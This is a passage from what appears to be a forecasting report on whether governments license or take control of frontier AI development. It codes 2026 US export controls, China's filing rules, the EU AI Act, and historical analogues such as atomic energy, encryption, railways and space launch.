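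The Commerce Department lifted the controls in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that a Commerce letter on 26 June allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce acted roughly as a licensing agency would, first giving conditional permission for named users and then general permission in return for commitments.

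The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI complied, but told the government that this was not its preferred long-term arrangement. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, whereas Anthropic had been left without a choice.

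The code for GPT-5.6 depends on whether officials could reject individual partners, and the accounts differ on this. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had "shared" the participation of its first partners with the government. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. The practice entry is 1 if OpenAI only passed on a list of names, and 3 if officials could remove a name from it. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can share a list that officials must also approve, and a company in this position has reasons to use the milder word.

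### Did the United States start licensing?

Dean Ball had worked on the administration's AI strategy as a White House staffer. When the president signed the June order, Ball argued that its voluntary testing programme would really be an involuntary system of preapproval. By the end of the month he thought that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his own newsletter, he added that nobody knew what a company had to do to get its licence, and that this included the officials handing them out. (The essay opens with a notice that it does not represent OpenAI's views, which is worth remembering because one of its two cases is an OpenAI launch.)

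However, section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section on frontier models may be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model.

However, the clause limits only what officials can do under that section of the order, not any power they have under other laws. If Just Security is right about the export statute, the directive of 12 June did not conflict with the order. A company that felt forced to seek approval also could not sue under section 3(c), because under another clause the order creates no enforceable rights against the government. The text is therefore enough to score the order itself 0 in the law column, but it is poor evidence about everything else.

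Ball also wrongly predicted in his essay that officials would refuse every laboratory's request to release a model to the public until they had a safety standard they trusted. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, and the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release on 8 July, about a month before it reportedly finished its testing framework. This error matters less for his description of the regime, because official approval is still permission if the company could not have released the model without it.

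Duration is the bigger problem for his reading. The known restrictions lasted 26 days, from 12 June to 8 July. They would meet the 90-day minimum only if developers still needed clearance on 9 September, the ninetieth day. Public evidence for the later weeks is thin. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believed the government expected early access to new models and constant consultation around launches, but access and consultation score only 1 if the company can then launch regardless of what officials think. On 9 September, a group of advocates wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) describes a confidential process of government access, which an outside coder can't score.

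The Fable 5 directive may not have been aimed at frontier models in general. Just Security mentions speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of the quarrel in February. If so, the directive is weak evidence of how officials treat Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI came under pressure over GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which makes this explanation less likely, though that pressure was much milder.

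The practice entry was probably 3 for those 26 days and at least 2 afterwards. Commerce still has the legal power that it apparently used on 12 June, and could send another letter at any time. Developers now know that officials will use this power against a commercial model without warning, so the country did not return to where it had been in May.

The choice of code changes what remains to be forecast. On Ball's reading, the United States moved into licensing after about three and a half years in the open regime, so forecasters should now ask how long licensing will last and whether Congress will put it into law. On the sheet's coding, the country has not changed regime in nearly four years, and forecasters still have to predict the first change. Settling the disagreement would require evidence of a company that launched a model after 8 July despite official objections, or shelved one because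 officials refused it.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord's four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. All four layers report within the company. No government official approves anything, so the code is 0.

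The accord could still become binding in other ways. It says that every company training frontier models should adopt the four layers, and that it may make sense "over time" to turn them into law. Arnold & Porter adds that customers could write them into contracts, and that courts could treat them as the standard of reasonable care even for companies that never signed. These changes would create legal duties about how to run a laboratory, but they would amount to a licence only if somebody also gained the power to refuse a launch.

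Executive Order 14434, which the president signed on the same day, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Anyone building a dataset by searching federal documents for the old term will therefore miss many of those written after September 2026. The order puts no obligations on private companies. It gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new statutory definition. If Congress adopted it, the definition could widen or narrow the coverage of existing laws, but it would not change the regime.

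Neither document pointed towards licensing. At the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Within a week, however, the president had created the Super Intelligence Force, which might recommend stronger measures. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces his announcement of 4 October. The force coordinates federal policy and reports to the president and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which might punish companies for breaking their public promises.

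The force adopted its charter in mid-October and asked the president's science council to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, the force has 120 days to recommend the federal government's role in regulation. That deadline falls in the first half of February 2027, depending on the starting date. The force also told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). If companies now report because they fear the consequences of not reporting, the practice entry for release rises to 1.

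On 3 December officials met the six companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They said only that they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. The entry stays at 0 if a company that misses a date goes on launching models undisturbed. If officials delay its next launch, the accord has started to work as a condition of release.

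### State laws

American states can have their own regimes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. Both laws score 1 because neither requires approval before a launch.

The president tried to stop such laws with Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. Ball recalls that a leaked draft from seven months before his essay called the catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion". The same administration pulled a frontier model off the market well under a year after that draft, so an administration's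 stated philosophy is a weak guide to what it will do even a few months later.

### China

China's move to licensing dates from 15 August 2023, when its interim rules on generative AI services took effect. Anyone who offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the authorities. In law, the filing is close to a notice that the company sends in before continuing, though the authorities can also suspend a service that breaks the rules, so the law is entry 2.

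In practice, officials examine and test a model before they accept the filing, and companies wait for the result. Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot for invited users only in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after officials approved it. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had 302 services on its list. Companies that build an application on a listed model go through a simpler registration. The practice entry for public release has been 3 for more than three years.

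This is the firmest transition in the record, but the rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Under them, a company needs no approval to train a model or use one internally, and Chinese laboratories have continued to publish open weights for the rest of the world. China's 2022 filing requirement for recommendation algorithms was a reporting duty, since companies could file up to ten working days after launch, though one could argue that the transition came then.

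In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed a second kind of licence in a draft revision of the list of technologies that need permission for export. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, including large models above certain thresholds, agents for defence and critical infrastructure, chip designs and computing clusters.

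The Chinese draft would require a licence only for transferring a model's weights, and the ministry said that foreigners could go on using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Weights that are already public would be exempt, according to an analysis that Shivam cites, as they would have to be in practice. The American directive against Fable 5, by contrast, cut off foreigners' access to a model whose weights had never left the company.

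Open-weight models are also hard to code. A ministry spokesperson promised them "immediate clearance upon filing". The entry for open weights is 1 if every filing leads to clearance, because developers then only have to notify the state, and 3 if officials can delay or reject a filing. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what the promise meant in practice. The history of China's domestic filing system gives good reason to doubt that filing will be a formality. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it could close off its open models but is not doing so now.

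The consultation closed on 15 November 2026. No final version had been reported by early December, so the right entry is "draft", with the date of the last check. If the controls become final, they will add a licence in the export row, but they won't count as a new transition for the country as a whole, which has been in a licensed regime since 2023.

### The European Union

The EU has the most detailed law of the three, but it does not require a licence for frontier models. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which other companies build into many different products. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that use their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks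 they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU moved from 1 to 2 on the scale because the Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

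Under the AI Act, a developer notifies the Commission, launches the model, and keeps selling it unless the Commission acts. A licensing requirement would keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it. The Commission also has to build a case against a particular model, whereas a licensing agency can wait for the developer to prove that the model is safe. The power to withdraw a model can still worry a developer as much as a licensing requirement.

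The voluntary part of the European system is easier to assess than its American counterpart because the Commission published it. It is a code of practice from July 2025 that shows developers one way to comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, which is the kind of refusal a coder looks for. The Act allows this because companies can show compliance in other ways.

European practice could drift towards licensing without any amendment to the Act. Developers might wait for a private signal from the Commission before each launch, and officials might come to expect this. A late European launch isn't enough to show it, because companies also delay products while their own lawyers study the rules. The coder needs evidence that officials asked for the delay and that the company thought it could not refuse. In August 2027, the Act's duties will also begin to apply to models that were on the market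 before August 2025. This would not be a transition, because the same rules would only be reaching more models.

### How many transitions

A strict count follows the coding sheet and includes a transition only if developers needed approval, in law or in well-documented practice, for at least 90 days after the requirement took effect. A loose count includes any approval requirement from the day the government issued it, however briefly it lasted. Neither count includes drafts. Transitions that appear in both counts are clear, and those that appear only in the loose count are disputed.

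The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 overlapped by several days and involved companies in the same country, so they count as one period of licensing, from 12 June to 8 July 2026. A reversal is a return from a licensed regime to an open one, so revoking the 2023 reporting duty does not count as one.

These counts could change if one unpublished document shows that American developers still needed clearance on 9 September 2026. The strict count would then include the June transition and rise from one to two. The loose count would no longer include the July reversal, unless the requirement ended later in the year. No event in any of the three jurisdictions came close to state control.

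None of the US federal measures was an act of Congress. Presidents and their officials introduced them quickly and dropped several just as quickly, while the Chinese rules and the European regulation have stayed in force. The evidence is only suggestive because there are so few cases, but it is a reason to expect American transitions to be more frequent and shorter-lived for as long as Congress does not legislate.

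| Jurisdiction | Clear transitions | Disputed transitions | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 2 (January 2025, June 2026) | 0 transitions, 0 reversals | 2 transitions, 2 reversals |
| China | 1 (August 2023) | 0 | 1 transition, 0 reversals | 1 transition, 0 reversals |
| European Union | 0 | 0 | 0 transitions, 0 reversals | 0 transitions, 0 reversals |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 1 transition, 0 reversals | 3 transitions, 2 reversals |

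## Which past technologies to compare with

From 2023 to 2026, the United States, China and the European Union had one clear transition and two disputed ones, too few to show how often regimes change. Older technologies supply more cases, but forecasters who use them need to separate who built the first working version of a technology from how control of it changed afterwards.

The people who invent a technology may not be the ones who later control it. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane without the government, yet by the Second World War the big American aircraft makers were working for the military. A wartime government project built the first nuclear reactor, but private companies later owned and ran most American nuclear power stations. Counting who invented past technologies helps forecast whether Washington will build the next major AI system itself. The count is of little use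 for forecasting whether Washington will take over or start licensing companies that already lead the field, because that would be a change of control after the technology was invented.

### Who built the first version

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* is based on the most careful count. Its 35 American innovations came from existing lists and databases, which limited the freedom to pick convenient examples.

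| Reference class | How the organisers found the cases | Government-led | Smallest count that gives this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Economists' list of technologies with many uses and wide effects | 40% | 2 of 5 |
| Ambitious science and engineering | List of feasible technologies that a serious field was trying to build | 63% | 5 of 8 |
| Dual-use technologies | Published list of developments with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% | 4 of 7 |
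| Megaprojects | Database of projects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% | 7 of 9 |
| Past AI developments | Historically significant American models with over 1,000 citations | 23% | 3 of 13 |

The last column shows minimum class sizes, calculated from the percentages on the assumption that each case is a plain yes or no. The real classes may be larger. But even these minimums add up to 42, more than the total of 35 innovations, so some innovations must belong to more than one class and the five rows are not independent evidence. The classes are also probably small. If there were nine megaprojects, recoding one from yes to no would lower the share from 78% to 67%.

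For equal weights, the organisers' statistical tool gives a 59% chance that the government led the project, but the 90% interval runs from 21% to 88%, which rules out very little. The tool uses a linear regression to estimate how much each feature, such as being very expensive or having harmful uses, raises or lowers that chance. It then predicts the chance for a technology with the features the user has chosen, so its result differs from the average of the five shares, which is 52%.

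The organisers left out innovations that other countries developed or helped develop, including the steam engine, the railway, antibiotics and the Human Genome Project. This suits their question, because they assumed that the AI system would first appear in the United States. The lists also favour technologies that were successfully built. That bias does little harm to a forecast that already assumes success, but it matters a lot when forecasting whether the US government will *start* an AI project, because the relevant history then includes failures such as the nuclear-powered bomber, which the government abandoned in 1961 after about fifteen years of work.

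Where the government did lead, it usually worked through a consortium or a private contractor. Military or intelligence agencies controlled 77% of the government-led projects, based on a simple average across the classes.

The exploratory count that coded the digital electronic computer as one-third US-controlled gives a much lower figure of 28%, with the US government controlling 7.7 of 27.5 important innovations from 1886 to 2023. The two counts are not independent, because Bill Anderson-Samways co-wrote the workshop report and compiled most of the cases for the exploratory count. They differ partly because the exploratory count includes technologies from outside the United States, which lowers the US government's share. If, for illustration, 60% of its cases were American, the US government would have controlled about 47% of those, close to the 52% average above.

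The exploratory count also splits its cases by period and by cost:

| Group | Cases | Controlled by the US government | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| Over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Both differences are in the direction most people would expect, but neither is statistically significant. The gap between war and peace is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 17, and the gap between costly and cheaper projects is 13 points, with a standard error of about 20. One more government-led invention among the twelve peacetime cases would raise that group's share from 19% to 28%. The war cases also come, in effect, from one long period between 1914 and the end of the Cold War, so anything else distinctive about those decades, such as a fast-growing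 federal research budget, could produce the same gap.

Critics have attacked the exploratory count's coding. The count gives the government no credit for the aeroplane, because the Wright brothers invented it, and none for decoding the human genome, although the US government started, directed and mostly funded the Human Genome Project. One critic pointed out that by the same logic AI can't be government-controlled either, since a few academics invented neural networks decades ago with little government involvement. The count's author replied that a mix of stages is a reasonable approximation, because nobody knows whether the stage that matters for advanced AI will be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale, or a new combination of existing methods.

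I think the critic has the stronger argument, at least for forecasts about AI companies. The stage that matters for those forecasts is when organised teams build large systems, and coding aviation by its first flight misses it. But recoding every case at the industrial stage could raise or lower the share, and nobody has done it. Until somebody does, a forecaster asking who will build a given AI system in the United States could reasonably start anywhere from about a quarter to a half. The low end is close to the record of past AI models, many of which were cheap enough for a university to build, and the high end gives more weight to cost and military value.

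### Atomic energy: from monopoly to licences

*Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* treats the politics of a strategic technology as a life cycle in which the state, companies and researchers compete for control. On that view, a forecaster has to follow each technology through time rather than give it a single label. Four American histories show how control can change.

The US government began with a monopoly on atomic energy. The army had built the field in secret during the war, so there was no private industry for the state to displace. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Public Law No. 585), Congress found that the bomb's military significance was "evident" but that its civilian effects could not yet be determined. It put a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of all fissionable material. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer,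 2024), the Commission also took ownership of the related technical information, and the law forbade exchanges with other nations about industrial uses. The law's patent section revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, with compensation for the owners.

The Soviet bomb test of 1949 and improvements in reactors undermined the monopoly. The test ended any hope of keeping the knowledge American. Reactors had improved enough for the navy to launch an atomic submarine by February 1954. President Eisenhower recalled that such a submarine had seemed of doubtful practicality in 1946, in a message to Congress on 17 February 1954 that the American Nuclear Society quotes in *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*.

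Congress ended eight years and one month of state control of civilian reactors in August 1954. The new law let the Atomic Energy Commission license private companies to use nuclear materials and to build and run reactors (US Department of Energy, *Nuclear Age Timeline*, 1993). Eisenhower gave money as one reason for the law in his *Statement by the President* (1954), saying private investment would eventually "relieve the taxpayer of the enormous cost" of commercial atomic power.

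However, Congress kept nuclear fuel in government ownership. Section 52 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* applied this rule to all "special nuclear material", and a Budget Bureau official complained about it in a letter to Eisenhower published by the Eisenhower Foundation. Companies leased their fuel from the government for another ten years. Congress repealed the ownership rule on 26 August 1964 but kept the Commission's power to regulate the same material, according to notes to the US Code reprinted by CustomsMobile. The state kept control of weapons throughout. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a commentary on the original law from The President and the Bomb, finds that the 1954 Act made no substantial change to the section on making and holding them.

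US state control of atomic energy ended in 1954 for reactors, in 1964 for ownership of the fuel, and never for bombs. A dataset with one row for "atomic energy" can record only one of these outcomes. The case is also better evidence about how state control ends than about how it begins, because the government never had to take the technology from anyone. Advanced AI starts from the opposite position, with private companies in the lead.

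### Encryption: an export licence that outlived its purpose

Until the 1970s, the US government was practically the only maker and user of encryption. Then computers gave businesses a reason to use it, and publicly funded academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency (NSA) feared that good encryption abroad would make foreign communications harder to intercept.

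According to Vermeer, the agency asked the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research, without success. It also warned a professional engineering society that a symposium on cryptography would break the arms-export rules, which led to bad press and hearings in Congress. In 1979 it opened talks with universities instead, and they agreed on a limited security review of research papers.

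For about two decades, the US government classified encryption products as munitions and barred companies from exporting strong ones unless the product reserved a key for authorised government access. American companies could still sell strong encryption at home without a licence. On the coding sheet, this would be a 3 for export and a 0 for domestic release.

The growth of the commercial internet led the US government to relax its export controls on encryption. Banks, shops and hospitals needed encryption, and American software companies were losing foreign sales to competitors that faced no such controls. In 1996 a National Research Council report concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list that November, and in January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed exports of most products after a one-time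 technical review. Anyone could publish encryption source code online after notifying the government, so the entry for source code fell from 3 to 1. The review required for other products is still rather like a licence, so a strict coder could argue that this spell of control has never fully ended.

Vermeer judges that the export controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though determined users, probably the ones the NSA cared about most, got it anyway. The controls also made domestic security worse by slowing the adoption of strong products at home. The 2026 directive on Fable 5 had a similar side effect on American customers. Some systems still supported deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption long after the rules ended, and researchers were finding security holes linked to it as late as 2023.

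This regime lasted about twenty years even though the users it was mainly aimed at could get around it. Expecting a control to be ineffective is therefore a poor reason to predict that it will be reversed early.

### Railways and telephones: seized and returned

The railways are a clear American case of the state taking over a working private industry. Private companies owned and ran them in 1917, and a federal commission regulated their rates. After the United States entered the First World War, the companies set up a joint board to coordinate traffic, but loaded freight cars still piled up around the eastern ports.

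President Wilson took possession of the railways on 28 December 1917, using a power that Congress had included in an army funding law sixteen months earlier. A further law in March 1918 promised the owners a yearly payment based on their average earnings over the three years to June 1917, and required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty taking effect. The owners kept their shares throughout.

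After the war, the head of the federal railway administration asked Congress for five more years of control, and the railway unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. Congress refused both, and the companies got their railways back on 1 March 1920, after 26 months of federal control.

When the US government returned the railways to their owners in 1920, the Transportation Act newly required them to get federal approval to build a line, abandon an old one or issue shares. The industry had gone from private control to state control and then to something much closer to licensing, so coding the return as a simple reversal would miss the change.

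The government controlled telephones and telegraphs for a shorter time. Congress authorised a takeover in July 1918, when telegraph workers were threatening to strike. The Post Office assumed control on 1 August and returned the companies a year later. The armistice came after the first 102 days, so nearly three-quarters of this wartime measure took place after the fighting had stopped. The postmaster general had favoured public ownership for years before the war gave him the opportunity, so somebody watching for a similar move today should look at which officials already want control.

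### Space launch: a licence that opened a market

In the early 1980s the government ran every American orbital launch, even when a private company had built the rocket and owned the satellite. No law banned private launches, but no agency was responsible for approving them. When Space Services, a Texas company, launched a small suborbital rocket in 1982, it had to collect permissions from several agencies, including the State Department, which treated the flight as an export.

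The United States set up a licensing system for commercial space launches in 1984 because European rockets were competing for satellite customers and the Reagan administration wanted private companies to take over the older rockets that the Space Shuttle was supposed to replace. An executive order in February made the Department of Transportation the single point of contact, and the Commercial Space Launch Act of 30 October gave it the power to issue licences. Companies had reason to welcome the law because one known procedure was easier to deal with than several improvised ones. American AI companies that face unwritten clearance rules could welcome licensing for the same reason.

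The launch market changed years after the law did. The subsidised Shuttle kept carrying commercial satellites until the Challenger disaster of January 1986, after which Reagan took most of that business away from it. The first licensed launch came in March 1989, more than four years after the Act. A coder would record 1984 as the year the law changed and 1989, or 1986 at the earliest, as the year practice changed.

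The licensed regime has continued ever since, but in 2004 Congress barred regulators from writing most rules to protect the people on board, and it has extended that ban several times. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, single out launch regulation as especially relevant to AI. The office that issues the licences ranked in the 98th percentile of federal agencies on their combined measure, level with the nuclear regulator.

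### The spells side by side

The four histories contain six spells, because atomic energy has two and the wartime takeovers happened separately.

| Case | Change at the start | Trigger | Legal act | Length | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Army project to civilian state monopoly | The bomb | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | 8 years 1 month | Opened to licensed companies in 1954 |
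| Civilian reactors, 1954 | State-controlled to licensed | Better reactors, public cost | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | 72 years so far | None |
| Encryption exports, late 1970s | Government use only to licensed exports | Fear of losing foreign intelligence | Arms-export rules | About 20 years | Relaxed from 1996 to 2000 |
| Railways, 1917 | Private to state-controlled | Freight congestion in wartime | Army funding law of 1916 | 2 years 2 months | Returned in 1920 under tighter rules |
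| Telephones, 1918 | Private to state-controlled | War and a threatened strike | Joint resolution of July 1918 | 1 year | Returned in 1919 |
| Space launch, 1984 | State-run in practice to licensed | Foreign competition, privatisation policy | Commercial Space Launch Act | 42 years so far | None |

The average length of a spell depends heavily on whether the two unfinished ones are counted. The four finished spells lasted about 8 years on average. Including the two unfinished ones at their current length raises the average to about 24 years, which is still too low because both are continuing. Leaving out unfinished spells makes regimes look less stable than they are, and a method for converting spell lengths into rates has to account for this.

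I'd be careful about concluding from the table that licensing lasts for decades and seizure for a year or two. Both of the licensed periods that are still running began as a loosening of state control, so the companies gained from them and had little reason to fight the licence itself. Licensing frontier AI would take away a freedom that developers already have. The encryption rules are a closer comparison, because businesses increasingly saw them as a burden, and they were eventually relaxed.

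The short seizures were also temporary by design. Congress tied the return of the railways to the peace treaty before anyone knew how well federal control would work. If a future law puts AI laboratories under state control, its expiry clause may be a better guide to how long that control will last than any of these averages.

### How the famous cases mislead

Historians write far more about technologies whose control changed hands dramatically than about the many that companies developed for decades without special government interest. Suppose 10 out of 100 comparable technologies changed regime, and historians covered 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90. Someone relying on published histories would find 17 cases and conclude that 47% of technologies change regime, when the true share is 10%.

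The four histories above have this problem. Each was included because something happened in it, so they can help show how a change unfolds and what kind of law it uses, but not how often changes happen. Vermeer chose his own four technologies (nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering) mainly because influential people were already using them as models for AI. That is a sensible way to test popular analogies, but it produces a poor sample for estimating how often changes happen.

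Anderson-Samways and colleagues found that researchers had mostly picked case studies for AI regulation by intuition, so they scored agencies across the whole federal government on five measures, including the number of restrictions in their rules, the share of staff with doctorates and the size of their fines against large companies. The Environmental Protection Agency scored highest. They also wanted to measure attention to unlikely disasters, because such disasters are a large part of the case for regulating frontier AI, but they dropped this measure when they could not get valid results. Their method suits its purpose of finding agencies worth studying, but for estimating frequencies it has the same flaw as the histories, because it covers only agencies that already regulate something.

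A different choice of cases would also have changed the table. Including radio would make seizure look more common, because the US Navy took over commercial stations in 1917 and returned them in 1920. President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in April 1952, meant to prevent a strike, would not count under the 90-day rule because the Supreme Court ended it after 55 days. Including the internet would add a technology that moved from public funding to almost complete openness. It began on government networks, and the National Science Foundation handed over its main network to private companies in 1995.

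A fairer sample would start from a list compiled for another purpose, such as the economists' list of general-purpose technologies, and follow every entry from its first commercial use to the present. Most of these technologies probably never changed between open, licensed and state-controlled development, and we need to count them to calculate a base rate.

### War

The table's two seizures of a working private industry took place within about seven months of each other, under the same president and during the First World War, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The atomic monopoly grew out of the Second World War, and the encryption controls grew out of the Cold War. The table has no peacetime case of the US government taking over a private technology industry.

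A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of takeover separately for war and for peace. Suppose that the chance of a major war within ten years is 10%, the chance of a takeover of AI companies is 30% if the war comes, and 1% if it doesn't. All three numbers are assumptions for illustration. The overall chance is then

$$0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.01 = 0.039$$

or about 4%, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the war. Under assumptions like these, working out how likely a war is does more for the forecast than another study of the railways would.

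### What the state can hold on to

Governments controlled nuclear technology mainly through things that are hard to make and hide, such as enriched uranium, test explosions and missiles. Vermeer points out that the end products of AI are digital, and warns policymakers against any system that depends heavily on stopping the spread of software or model weights. Weights can be copied without removing the original, and anyone who copies them can make unlimited further copies, so in this respect they are much more like encryption software than like a reactor.

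Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which officials can find and count. The best comparison may therefore differ between rows of the coding sheet, with nuclear licensing used for permission to train and encryption for permission to publish or export weights. The nuclear comparison would fail if developers could train dangerous models on ordinary computers, and Vermeer thinks that effective control of the hardware might then be impossible.

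AI laboratories also differ from railways in how much they depend on people who can leave. When Wilson took over the railways, the track and most of the workers stayed. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, an engineer who spent several years at a frontier laboratory, argues that an AI company would fall apart under the same treatment, because a seized model is out of date within months and staying at the frontier depends on a small number of researchers, many of them already rich, who can leave whenever they like. In jhallard's scenario, the government first forces a laboratory to remove a model's refusals. Work slows down, a few senior people resign and investors start to worry. The government then rescues the company with loan guarantees in return for board seats, and ends up controlling a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier.

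The scenario is invented, as he makes clear, and it assumes that the government coerces one company while its rivals stay free to hire the people who leave. Wilson took over nearly the whole railway industry at once. If the US government did the same to every leading AI laboratory, unhappy researchers would have to go abroad or give up frontier work, so fewer might resign. But officials who even partly accepted his argument would have good reason to prefer a contract or a licence to a seizure. That preference fits the workshop's data on 35 innovations, in which consortia and contracts were common and nationalisation never happened.

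## How to measure AI progress for these forecasts

Past technologies give forecasters a starting estimate, but those who expect tighter control of AI usually do so because the systems keep getting more capable. Forecasters who use that argument need a progress metric, a measure of how advanced AI is. A metric can serve as a legal threshold, with a rule that applies to any model above a certain number. It can also serve as a predictor, if a rise in the number makes government action more likely.

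The same number rarely works well as both a legal threshold and a predictor of government action. A developer needs to know, ideally before training starts, which side of the threshold its model will fall on. A predictor has to change before governments act and track something that officials notice. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the American directive of June 2026 as a licence requirement for two named models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials apparently acted because of what users might get Fable 5 to do, so anyone waiting for a model to cross a numerical threshold would have had no warning.

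The historical record can't show which metric predicts best. Training compute, model size, test scores and the number of users have all risen since 2023, so they all correlate with tighter rules, and one clear transition and two disputed ones are too few to separate them statistically. A forecaster therefore has to choose a metric mainly by asking how a change in it would influence decision-makers.

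### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. One way to estimate it is to multiply the number of chips, the training time, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed they actually reach. Another starts from the model itself:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters that process each token (a short piece of text) and $D$ is the number of tokens in training. For each parameter and token, training uses about two operations to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

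Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the network works on any given token. $N$ then includes only the active parameters. To go by its name, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens (an assumption for illustration), the total is

$$6 \times (9.5 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 2.0 \times 10^{25}$$

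Someone who used all 2.4 trillion parameters by mistake would get about 5 × 10²⁵⁺¹, or 25 times too much.

Outsiders usually have to estimate training compute because developers seldom publish the figures, and an estimate near a threshold leaves it uncertain whether the model is above or below it. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the best estimate is 8 × 10²⁵, and the standard error is a factor of two. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds the threshold is about 37%.

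The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, where a small specialised model might be dangerous.

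American officials chose 10²⁶ operations as a proxy for what they expected models of that size to be able to do. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* quotes a draft of the Biden administration's export rule, dated 10 December 2024. Officials wrote that technical experts across the government agreed that the next generation of models would make it significantly easier to threaten national security, partly because non-experts could develop weapons of mass destruction. They equated that generation with 10²⁶ operations, a figure based on how efficiently developers could train models in 2024.

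Training compute is a poor measure of a model's abilities. Developers can improve a trained model's answers by letting it compute for longer, which doesn't add to its training compute. They can also train a small model on a large model's outputs, which gives it some of the large model's abilities with a fraction of the compute. The most important problem for a long-range forecast is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

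### How a compute threshold drifts

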